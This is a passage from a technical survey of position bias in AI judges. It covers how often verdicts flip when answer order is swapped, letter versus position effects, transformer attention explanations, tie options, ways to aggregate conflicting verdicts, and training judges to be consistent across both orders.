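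The two small models were right in only one of the two orders on 25% to 30% of questions. The paper attributes this to random variation, and its repeated runs support that. With the order fixed, the 7B model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was right in only one order on just 5 of 1,037 questions, so the shuffle can have had very little effect on correctness for the strongest models. But a model that can answer nearly every question rarely needs to fall back on position. Requiring a correct choice in both orders lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by about 1 point on these questions and by about 14 points on ReasoningJudgeBench, where it had to choose between two long answers to a hard problem. A good result on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will behave on a difficult one.

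Newer judges can still change their verdicts when the answers are swapped. In *CompareDR* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared research reports in both orders and reversed its choice of winner on 6.5% of 6,783 comparisons. *CompareDR* chose GPT-5.5 partly because it reversed less often than other candidates, so other recent models may do worse. The reports had no answer key, but on a test with one, that reversal rate would put the strict score about 3 points below average accuracy.

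## Why a verdict changes when the order changes

Order affects verdicts much more on hard questions than on easy ones, probably because position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better. This explains well when judges change their verdicts, but not why some favor the first answer and others the second. To explain these preferences, researchers have looked at the letters that label the answers and at how language models process text.

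### Judges flip more when they are unsure

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied how much information five models had. They used 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and told the models to reply with only A or B. The easiest version included a passage containing the answer. The second version left the passage out. In the third, both options were irrelevant, and the experimenters treated one as correct for scoring.

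They also used 14,346 pairs of longer answers that people had rated, and 807 pairs of Reddit replies in which one reply had changed the original poster's mind. The models received the replies without the post.

The table gives the position gap in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model did better when the correct option was at A.

| Model | Passage shown | No passage | Neither option correct | Rated answers | Reddit replies |
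|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 | 17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 | 28.3 | −64.2 |

When given the passage, every model except Llama was over 90% accurate in both positions. For all five models, the gap between positions widened without the passage and widened again when neither option was correct.

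Labruna and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that. Part of the growth could occur without any change in bias, because in the earlier model of skill and bias, a fixed bias affects accuracy more when skill is low. If we leave out unreadable outputs and assume the questions are equally hard, Llama's estimated skill falls from 2.3 to 0.2 without the passage, while its bias rises only from 0.55 to 0.66. Most of the wider gap therefore comes from lost skill. When neither option is correct, the estimated bias rises to 1.8, so Llama does rely more on position in that case.

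Uncertainty doesn't determine which position a model favors. Phi-4 favored B without the passage and A when neither option was correct. On the Reddit replies, all five models favored the second reply. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online discussions that a later argument often rebuts or improves on an earlier one, but they didn't test this.

Shi and colleagues used the difference in quality between two answers to study uncertainty. They measured this difference by how far a model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 50%, counting ties and inconsistent pairs as half a win. Order consistency was lowest when the win rate was near 50% and rose toward either extreme.

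Some of that pattern comes from the measure itself. A judge that flips on every pair always produces a win rate of 50%, and a win rate of 90% is possible only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of pairs. The Italian experiment is better evidence because the experimenters changed the difficulty themselves. Shi and colleagues' regressions still help rule out length as an explanation, since the lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt added almost nothing to predictions of consistency.

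*One Bias Score, Two Factors* provides question-level evidence from 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice tests, with answers read from letter probabilities. Answers flipped more often on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. When a question that flipped is compared with one that didn't, the top two probabilities are closer on the flipped question about 85% of the time. The figure is still 76% among questions the model got wrong in every order, so closeness isn't just a proxy for accuracy. However, the study didn't manipulate uncertainty, so it can't show that uncertainty caused the flips.

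Judges can also differ in which position they favor, and how strongly, on the same material. Zhang and colleagues gave three judges the same pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one pair. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges chose a score from a five-point list, different models favored different places in the list, even with identical prompts.

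### The letter or the place

An ordinary swap can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first place, but moving each text together with its label can. Suppose the two answers are X and Y:

| Layout | Judge that favors the letter A | Judge that favors the first place |
|---|---|---|
| A: X, then B: Y | Picks X | Picks X |
| A: Y, then B: X | Picks Y | Picks Y |
| B: Y, then A: X | Picks X | Picks Y |

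The second row is the ordinary swap, and both judges change their verdicts. In the third row, the texts change places but keep their original labels. Compared with the first row, only the judge that favors the first place changes its verdict. The third layout can't replace the ordinary swap, because a judge that always says A would look perfectly consistent on it.

Another method is to relabel the answers 1 and 2. If the bias disappears, the letters probably caused it. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret, because a judge may favor "1" for the same reasons it favored "A".

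*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tested the effect of shuffling the option letters and of removing them. Shuffling the letters, so that B could mark an option in any place, hardly changed the bias. Removing them and asking for the text of the answer reduced it notably. The paper concluded that a preference for particular letters was a primary cause of the bias. The bias that remained without letters was irregular, and for two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased it on some tests.

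*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and found it inconclusive because the effect varied so much between models. It then replaced the letters with rare symbols with no natural order. The models still favored some symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably.

Position can matter even without labels, at least when models write questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote four candidate answers and marked the correct one. When the prompt left out the letter labels, they put the correct answer first more often. The labels had apparently weakened a preference for the first position. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because writing a question is a different task from judging answers.

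Renaming the assistants on MT-Bench only partly fixed Claude-v1's inconsistency, which also suggests a mixture of name and position preferences. Finding out which preference a particular judge has requires testing that judge.

### How often answers change and where they land

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* separates how often a model flips from how strongly its flips favor certain letters. When every option appears equally often at each letter, a question with a consistent answer adds one choice to every letter. Only flipped questions can make the totals uneven. The paper proves that

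unevenness of all choices = flip rate × unevenness of choices on flipped questions

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. The paper calls the last factor "positional skew".

The 200-pair judge used earlier named A in 224 of its 400 verdicts, or 56%, which is 6 points above an even split. It flipped on 22% of pairs, and on those pairs it named A 77% of the time, which is 27 points above even. Multiplying 27 by 0.22 gives the same 6 points. A judge that flipped twice as often with half the skew would also name A in 56% of its verdicts.

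The radiator question from the first section shows both factors, since it counts as a flip and Phi-3-mini chose A in every rotation. In two of the three rotations it got wrong, A led the correct answer by only 56% to 44%, so the model would have chosen correctly in those two if its bias toward A had been slightly weaker.

Across models and tests, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew followed the model's general preference for certain letters. The study did not vary letters and positions separately, so that preference could be for the letter or the position.

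The paper also tested removing the preference with a correction called PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and divides it out of the letter probabilities on the rest. On tests with at least three options, this cut the average gap between a model's best and worst letter from 16.7 to 9.6 points. But the flip rate barely changed, because about as many questions started flipping (2.7%) as stopped (3.5%).

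Removing a fixed preference for one letter did not prevent most flips, so that preference probably did not cause most of them. The preference seems mainly to decide which letter a model picks when it is already unsure. A preference that changes from question to question could still cause many flips, because PriDe subtracts the same average from every question and so would not fully remove it.

### How a model processes two answers

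Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace order effects to two parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Both parts belong to attention, the operation through which each token draws information from other tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

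Here qᵢ is a list of d numbers representing the information relevant to token i, and kⱼ is a list of d numbers representing the information token j contains. The sum runs over every token m that token i can attend to.

The first part is causal attention, which lets a token use only itself and earlier tokens. The second is position encoding, which adjusts q and k according to where the tokens are. For a judge reading answer A and then answer B, the process is as follows:

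1. The tokens of answer A draw on the question and on each other. They can't use answer B, which comes later.
2. The tokens of answer B draw on the question and on answer A.
3. The verdict draws on both answers. Information from A can reach it directly or through the tokens of B, so A has an extra route.
4. Rotary position encoding, the most common kind, tends to give nearby tokens more weight. This helps B, which is closer to the verdict.

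On this account, causal attention favors the first answer, position encoding favors the second, and which effect is stronger depends on the model and the text. The other operations in a transformer treat a token the same way regardless of its position.

Wang and colleagues built PINE, a method that makes the output independent of answer order. It lets the words in each answer attend to the other answer, while within an answer each word still attends only to earlier words. It also assigns the answers new positions based on how relevant the model finds each one, calculated without position encoding. The model needs no retraining, but judging takes about twice as long.

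Wang and colleagues prove that the order of the answers can't affect the result under PINE. Without PINE, the average flip rate on RewardBench ranged from 10.2% for Llama-3-70B to 39.2% for Qwen1.5-4B. With PINE, the flip rate is zero by design, so the strict pair score equals average accuracy.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. These are results on the reasoning part of RewardBench:

| Judge | Correct answer at A | Correct answer at B | Mean of the two | Random order | PINE |
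|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases. But a random mixture of two orders should score between them, and three of these judges scored below both, so some other difference must have lowered the random-order figures. Compared with the mean of the two fixed orders, PINE raised scores by 4 to 6 points for three judges and by almost nothing for Llama-3-8B, and lowered the score by 7 points for Qwen1.5-72B.

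A second experiment gives mixed support to the idea that causal attention favors the first answer. Wang and colleagues stopped the second answer from drawing on the first but kept the position encoding. Llama-3-8B, which had done 14 points better with the correct answer first, then did 23 points better with it second, as the theory predicts. But Qwen1.5-7B's advantage with the correct answer first grew from 8 points to 17.

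Architecture makes order effects possible, but training must play a large part in which position a judge favors. On the full RewardBench, Qwen1.5-4B was right 29.5% of the time when the correct answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model in the same family did better when the correct answer came first, with 87.2% right compared with 75.7% when it came second.

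### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested whether a judge's internal activity shows that its verdict will depend on the order of the answers. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, just before it named an answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the judge would change its choice after a swap, using only the activations from the first order.

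The study used 534 JudgeBench pairs and tested each probe on questions left out of its training data. The baseline used the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two letters, the difference in answer length, and the answer it chose. The last two columns give the chance that a method ranks a random pair whose verdict flips above a random pair whose verdict is stable, where guessing gives 0.5.

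| Judge | Flip rate | Baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 |

The probe beat the baseline for every judge. It also worked on MT-Bench without further training, scoring from 0.685 to 0.853. Repeating 100 prompts changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, so random variation didn't cause the flips. Shaik and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so the repeats were a check on the setup.

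The activations evidently contain information about flips that the judge's confidence and letter scores don't. The probe can't show what that information is. It might reflect a close contest, a preference for a position, or some feature of the answers, and the judge may not use it to reach a verdict.

The judges' first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of flipping pairs. On a flipping pair, the judge picks a different answer in each order. Exactly one of the two answers is correct, so the judge is right in exactly one order. If it is right on 47% of flipping pairs in the first order, it must be right on the other 53% in the second. The two accuracies sum to 100% however the judge made its choices, so the 47% to 51% range is not evidence of guessing.

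A pair whose verdict flips counts as a failure in the strict score. For Qwen3-8B, 62.7% of pairs were stable. If its accuracy on those pairs were 60% to 69%, its strict score would be between 38% and 43%.

### Model size, language and reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placing the correct answer at each of the four letters in turn. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst letter. The last column averages the gaps in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

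| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, step-by-step reasoning | Other languages, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
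| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce position bias. The evidence for reasoning is stronger. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the English gap for six of the eight models, whereas the larger Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 became almost even across letters in its extended reasoning mode. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias, and extended reasoning lowered its accuracy.

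Worked examples in the prompt can also create a bias. Five of them raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 points to 56.9, and Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. A good result in English may not carry over to other languages. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, although its gaps in the other three languages were under 4.

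Current models can be very stable on MMLU. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* used 535 MMLU questions, each asking for a one-letter reply, to compare how often models changed their answers when a question was repeated unchanged and when its options were reordered. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of repeats and 1.6% of reorderings, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear order effect, changing its answer on 16.8% of repeats and 21.0% of reorderings.

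MMLU asks for short factual choices, but on CodeJudgeBench, where judges compare pieces of code, position gaps reached 14 points. Li and colleagues' measure can miss biases that cancel out across questions.

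## Swapped pairs when there is no correct answer

Some questions for AI judges have no answer key, such as which of two stories is better or whether mercy should outweigh consistency. A tester can still swap the options, but there is no right answer to score the judge against. The nearest equivalent is order consistency, which means the judge makes the same choice both times.

Consistency still limits how accurate a judge can be. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, although nobody knows which. A judge that flips on 45% of pairs is right in only one order on those, so its strict pair score can't exceed 55% and its average accuracy can't exceed 77.5%. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate. The same judge could prefer the worse answer in both orders on the other 55%, which would give it a strict score of zero and an average accuracy of 22.5%.

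Judges can also differ in taste. In *mimeo*, four judges read 112 pairs of answers and chose the answer in each pair that sounded more like a named expert. Two significantly preferred answers based on a model's stereotype of the expert to answers based on the expert's published work, and two had no clear preference. When the same four models graded 20 factual answers against a written key, they all gave the same score.

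A flip is also harder to interpret. Someone who likes two café names equally may pick whichever comes first, and that isn't a mistake. But a judge with a real preference may do the same if its position bias is stronger than the preference. The direction of the flips, which pairwiseLLM tests, can rule out random choice but can't distinguish these two cases. An indifferent judge that always breaks ties in favor of the first answer flips in only one direction, and so does a judge whose bias overrides its preferences.

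### Models that always name the same letter

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim show how this problem can distort measurements of a model's values. They wrote 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two values, such as candor and care. No law or safety rule settled any of them. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order.

Let P be the share of the 40 answers that chose the first of the two values, whichever letter it had. The paper summarizes a model's answers with an index called extremity:

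extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

A model scores 1 if it always chooses the same value on each dilemma, and 0 if it chooses each value half the time. A score of 0 does not necessarily mean that the model is neutral.

But a model that always answers B also scores 0. On a dilemma between fairness and the aggregate good, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so its P was exactly 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and chose fairness 93% of the time. Swapping the options removed the letter bias from Opus's average, which made the bias look like balanced judgment.

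To detect this, Won, Jang and Kim compare the letter the model picks most often in each order. If the letter is the same in both, they count the dilemma as locked.

| Model | Locked dilemmas, of 18 | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Grok-3 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.77 |
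| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The three models that look most neutral also have the most locked dilemmas. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two columns is −0.986, but the paper explicitly does not treat this as a statistical test. Both columns come from the same answers, and a locked dilemma has a P near 0.5, so it adds almost nothing to extremity. A model with 11 of 18 dilemmas locked can therefore score at most about 7/18, or 0.39, and Opus scored 0.34. The limit is approximate, and DeepSeek slightly exceeded its limit of zero because it answered B on only 95% of draws. The two columns would correlate strongly even if locking had nothing to do with the models' values, so the usual comparison with zero would be misleading.

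The dilemmas that aren't locked are more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas and Sonnet had 0.87 on its nine, so neither was neutral when the content of the options affected its answer.

Some locks also occur by luck. If a model has no preference and tosses a coin for each answer, its 20 answers in one order have a majority of A with probability 0.412, a majority of B with probability 0.412, and an even split otherwise. The chance of the same majority in both orders is

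2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.339

or about six dilemmas in 18. DeepSeek's 18 are far above this floor. A coin-tosser would reach Opus's 11 less than 2% of the time, but it would reach Sonnet's nine about 12% of the time, so the paper leaves Sonnet's case undecided. Counting majorities discards useful detail, though. Coin tossing would almost never produce 40 B's in a row, as Opus did on the fairness dilemma.

The locked share also depended on how the experimenters accessed the model and whether it could reason. The table's Claude figures come from Anthropic's command-line program. Opus's locked share fell from 0.61 in that program to 0.39 through the plain API, and to 0.22 with reasoning enabled. Sonnet's fell from 0.50 to 0.28 and 0.17 in the same settings. DeepSeek's fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when it had room to reason, and its extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

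Reasoning was off in both of the first two conditions, so it can't explain Opus's first drop. The cause may be the instructions that the command-line program adds to each prompt. When Won, Jang and Kim added a generic set of such instructions to the plain interface, Opus's P moved by 0.17 on average, though not toward its answers in the command-line program. Opus's second drop, from seven locked dilemmas to four, is small, and Opus used reasoning on only 17.6% of prompts when it was optional. Both counts are also close to or below the six expected from coin tossing. DeepSeek's drop is much larger, but its first condition combined a different program with a tight limit on output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

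A later experiment raised Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum. The number of locked dilemmas hardly changed, but it was never more than one of 18, so it had almost no room to fall.

Misreading replies can also create a lock. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original software took a letter from such sentences and recorded it as a choice, which made the dilemma look locked. Counting only replies that began with A or B removed the lock.

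None of this establishes a model's true values, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. It recommends reporting the locked share beside any measure of neutrality, and distrusting low extremity until the tester has ruled out locking.

### How often judges flip on close comparisons

Order matters most when two texts are very similar, as they often are in comparisons of taste. In April, Lech Mazur (2026) released a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. Mazur built it after GPT-5.4 kept favoring the first option in everyday comparisons. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared.

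*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* used 200 Guardian science articles, each with summaries by four models. Zarei, Chang and colleagues kept every summary to about a tenth of the article's length because, without that limit, judges chose the longer one about 74% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* describes a test called SAGE, which has six answers to each of 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

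| Test | Could the judge decline to choose? | Verdict changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's stories | Yes, but the rates cover decisive pairs only | Median 45%, highest 66% |
| Summaries | No | 24% to 53% |
| SAGE, easy | Yes | 7% to 28% |
| SAGE, hard | Yes | 25% to 57% |
| Advertisements | Yes | Average 31%, lowest 24% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because SAGE and the advertisement test count a change from a tie to a winner as a changed verdict, while Mazur's rates exclude undecided cases. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate on the stories, 20%, but its coverage was only 55%, so that rate may exclude many of the hard choices.

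GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. Random variation alone could produce at most 50%, so order must have affected its choices. On average, the models picked the first story 63% of the time. Many also rated it higher, by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, but Mistral Large 3 strongly favored the second.

SAGE shows most clearly how closeness matters, because the same judges and questions appear in both versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 7% on the easy version to 25% on the hard one, and GPT-5-Chat's rose from 14% to 44%. Only Gemini's rate matches the abstract, which says that both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include differences in taste and can't show how often one person would change their mind.

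The summary study also found that the favored position can depend on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Correcting for a first-position bias measured in one layout could therefore make the results worse in another.

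Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality, but their evidence is mixed. If they are right, one might expect flips mainly on the most similar summaries, but the average similarity score was 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs that didn't. The score measures overlap in meaning, though, and two nearly identical summaries can differ in quality if one gets an important fact wrong.

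### What a tie option changes

An obvious remedy is to let an indifferent judge say so. Zarei and colleagues repeated their test with an Equal option, which gives each swapped pair four possible outcomes. These are the results for GPT-5-mini when the article came first:

| Outcome over the two orders | Forced choice | With Equal |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary twice (a consistent winner) | 72.9% | 48.2% |
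| Same position twice (a strict reversal) | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Equal in one order only | not possible | 26.4% |
| Equal in both orders (a stable abstention) | not possible | 12.6% |

With the Equal option, reversals fell by more than half, but consistency also fell, from 72.9% to 60.8%, because GPT-5-mini often called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. Total disagreement between the orders rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Whether the Equal option appears to help therefore depends on whether a paper reports only reversals or total disagreement.

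Shi and colleagues use the same basic rule in their three-option tests. They count a tie in both orders as consistent, and a tie in only one order as inconsistent and leaning toward the first or second answer.

Ties also change the level of consistency expected by chance. For a judge that ignores the answers and says "first" with probability a, "second" with probability b and "tie" with probability t,

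chance consistency = 2ab + t²

If the verdicts that aren't ties split evenly between the two positions, chance consistency is lowest, at 33%, when a third of all verdicts are ties. For GPT-5-mini, 25.8% of verdicts were Equal, so with an even split of the rest, chance consistency would be about 34%.

Cohen's kappa, which Ai and colleagues use to compare judges with each other, can correct for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that the difference could be:

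κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For GPT-5-mini, κ between the verdicts in the two orders was about 0.46 under forced choice and 0.40 with the Equal option. The option still made the model's verdicts less stable, but by less than the 12-point fall in consistency suggests.

The opposite can happen when ties are common. In another version of the test, judges wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both the written analysis and the Equal option reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging on the same criteria without either. With both changes, GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 63.6% of comparisons when the summaries came first. But 68.3% of its verdicts were Equal, and a judge that ignored the summaries but gave each of the three verdicts as often as GPT-4o-mini did would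 have been consistent on about 50%. Only 8.9% of the comparisons had a consistent winner, and when GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it chose the same position twice about half the time. GPT-OSS-120b used Equal about as often but was consistent on 87.9%.

How often a judge declares a tie depends partly on the judge and its settings. On the same pairs of summaries, the share of Equal verdicts ranged from 0% to 26%. For GPT-OSS-120b, it fell from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 2.3% at high effort, but each setting was run only once. Instructions also differ between studies. Ai and colleagues told judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain, while judges comparing summaries by criterion were told to use ties sparingly.

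Offering a tie option can affect judges that almost never use it. DeepSeek-V3.1 said Equal on one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first, but its reversal rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the option was available. Repeating identical prompts changed only about 4% of its verdicts in the other layout, so random variation is unlikely to explain the increase. A tester who adds a tie option should therefore measure position bias again.

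Pairs that judges called equal in both orders were more similar on average (0.893) than pairs where judges named a winner in both orders (0.865), so stable ties seem to carry some information about the texts.

### Turning two conflicting verdicts into one result

After a flip, the tester has two conflicting verdicts but may need a single result. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on 100 prompts. It picks X in both orders on 40 prompts, picks Y in both orders on 20, and flips on the other 40.

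| Rule for flips | X's win rate | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie, worth half a win to each | 60% | 100 |
| Drop the pair | 67% | 60 |
| Choose a winner at random | 60% on average, usually 54% to 66% | 100 |

Counting flips as ties, as the MT-Bench rule does, makes sense if they reflect indifference. It gives the same win rate as averaging all 200 verdicts. But if position bias is hiding real preferences, the rule makes the models look closer than they are.

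Dropping the flips would give the right answer if the judge preferred X as often on the dropped pairs as on the rest. That is unlikely when flips are more common on close comparisons, and dropping them then exaggerates X's lead. It can also discard a lot of data. To rank three summaries of the same article without using any flips, a judge has to be consistent on all three pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 was consistent for only 117 of 800 sets of three when the article came first, compared with 352 for GPT-OSS-120b. At most 1.7% of the remaining rankings were circular, with the judge preferring one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A tester who drops flips should report how many, since two judges with the same win rates may have been scored on very different sets of pairs.

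Choosing a winner at random when the two verdicts disagree gives the same average as calling a tie, but adds noise. It is also equivalent to asking once in a random order, since both methods amount to picking one of the two verdicts at random. A tester who needs a winner for every pair and accepts this way of resolving disagreements can therefore ask only once per pair and save half the calls.

If the judge also rates how much better the winner is, the tester can use that rating instead. Zarei and colleagues asked for a strength from 1 to 3, counted it as positive for one summary and negative for the other, and added the scores from the two orders. A strong preference for X in one order and a slight preference for Y in the other then add up to a win for X. A bonus for the first position cancels if it is the same size in both orders. Even then, the judges agreed only moderately about which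 summary was better (κ of 0.29 to 0.52 between pairs of judges), although they ranked the four summarizing models in broadly the same order.

A statistical model can use conflicting verdicts without settling each flip. Ai and colleagues fitted one with terms for both order and ties. If v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of the first and second versions, the probabilities of the three verdicts are proportional to

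- first wins: v₁e^δ
- second wins: v₂
- tie: ν√(v₁v₂e^δ)

where δ measures the pull of the first position and ν the readiness to call ties. Take a judge that, for two equally strong versions, picks the first 60% of the time, picks the second 20% of the time and otherwise calls a tie. Its e^δ is 60/20 = 3, and the model attributes the imbalance to position instead of quality.

After this adjustment for order, people preferred an unlabeled advertisement late in the answer and a labeled one at the end. Seven of the eight judges preferred the end for both, so position bias doesn't fully explain their disagreement with people. The model assumes that δ is the same for every pair, but the judges of summaries often reversed their bias when the article moved. A tester who changes the prompt's layout should estimate δ separately for each version.

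## Training judges to be right in both orders

Developers can also use swapped pairs to train a judge. The simplest way is to include every training example in both orders. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) called this swap augmentation in *JudgeLM*. They had GPT-4 score pairs of answers and trained smaller models to reproduce its judgments. In each reversed copy, they swapped both the answers and their scores, so the judgment still favored the same answer.

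Suppose GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it came first. In the reversed copy, that answer is still marked as better, but it now comes second. The mistake stays in the training data, but the judge no longer learns from it to favor a position.

Adding reversed copies of the 3,500 training examples raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's order consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 ordinary examples instead gave about the same consistency (78.3%) and better agreement (78.9%), so the main advantage of reversed copies is that they need no new judgments from GPT-4.

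Models have been trained as judges since at least 2023, when *JudgeLM* appeared, but this training doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reversing the answers changed the accuracy of one trained judge, RRM-7B, from 75.8% to 29.6% on a test of instruction following. RRM-7B therefore can't have been right in both orders on more than 29.6% of the pairs.

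### Rewarding only pairs that are right twice

Swap augmentation treats the two orders as separate examples, so nothing in training depends on whether the judge got both right. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with both orders in the same training batch. It tested a reward that applies the strict pair score to each pair, giving 1 when the judge was right in both orders and 0 otherwise.

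They compared it with two simpler methods that reward each correct verdict separately. All three started from Llama-3.1-8B. The PPE Correctness test has about 12,700 answer pairs covering maths, science, coding and instruction following, and JudgeBench has 350. The averages and the "wrong in both" column follow from the published accuracies in each order.

| Training | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: strict pair score | PPE: wrong in both | JudgeBench: average accuracy | JudgeBench: strict pair score |
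|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 21.4% | 54.9% | 32.3% |
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 58.8% | 39.1% | 21.5% | 57.3% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, reward only if both right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 58.5% | 45.4% |

On PPE, adding the second order did little by itself. The stricter reward then raised the strict score by 4.8 points, while average accuracy fell by half a point. The judge became more consistent across the two orders without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench amounts to only about 12 pairs.

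Whitehouse and colleagues used separate rewards for their main models. They also trained a version that scores each answer without seeing the other. Order can't affect its scores, but it can give both answers the same score. At 8 billion parameters, this version had higher strict scores than any judge in the table, with 53.8% on PPE and 57.7% on JudgeBench.

### Comparing verdicts across orders

Xu and colleagues kept separate rewards but changed how training compares them. Both teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model produces several outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt. Each rollout gets an advantage:

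advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

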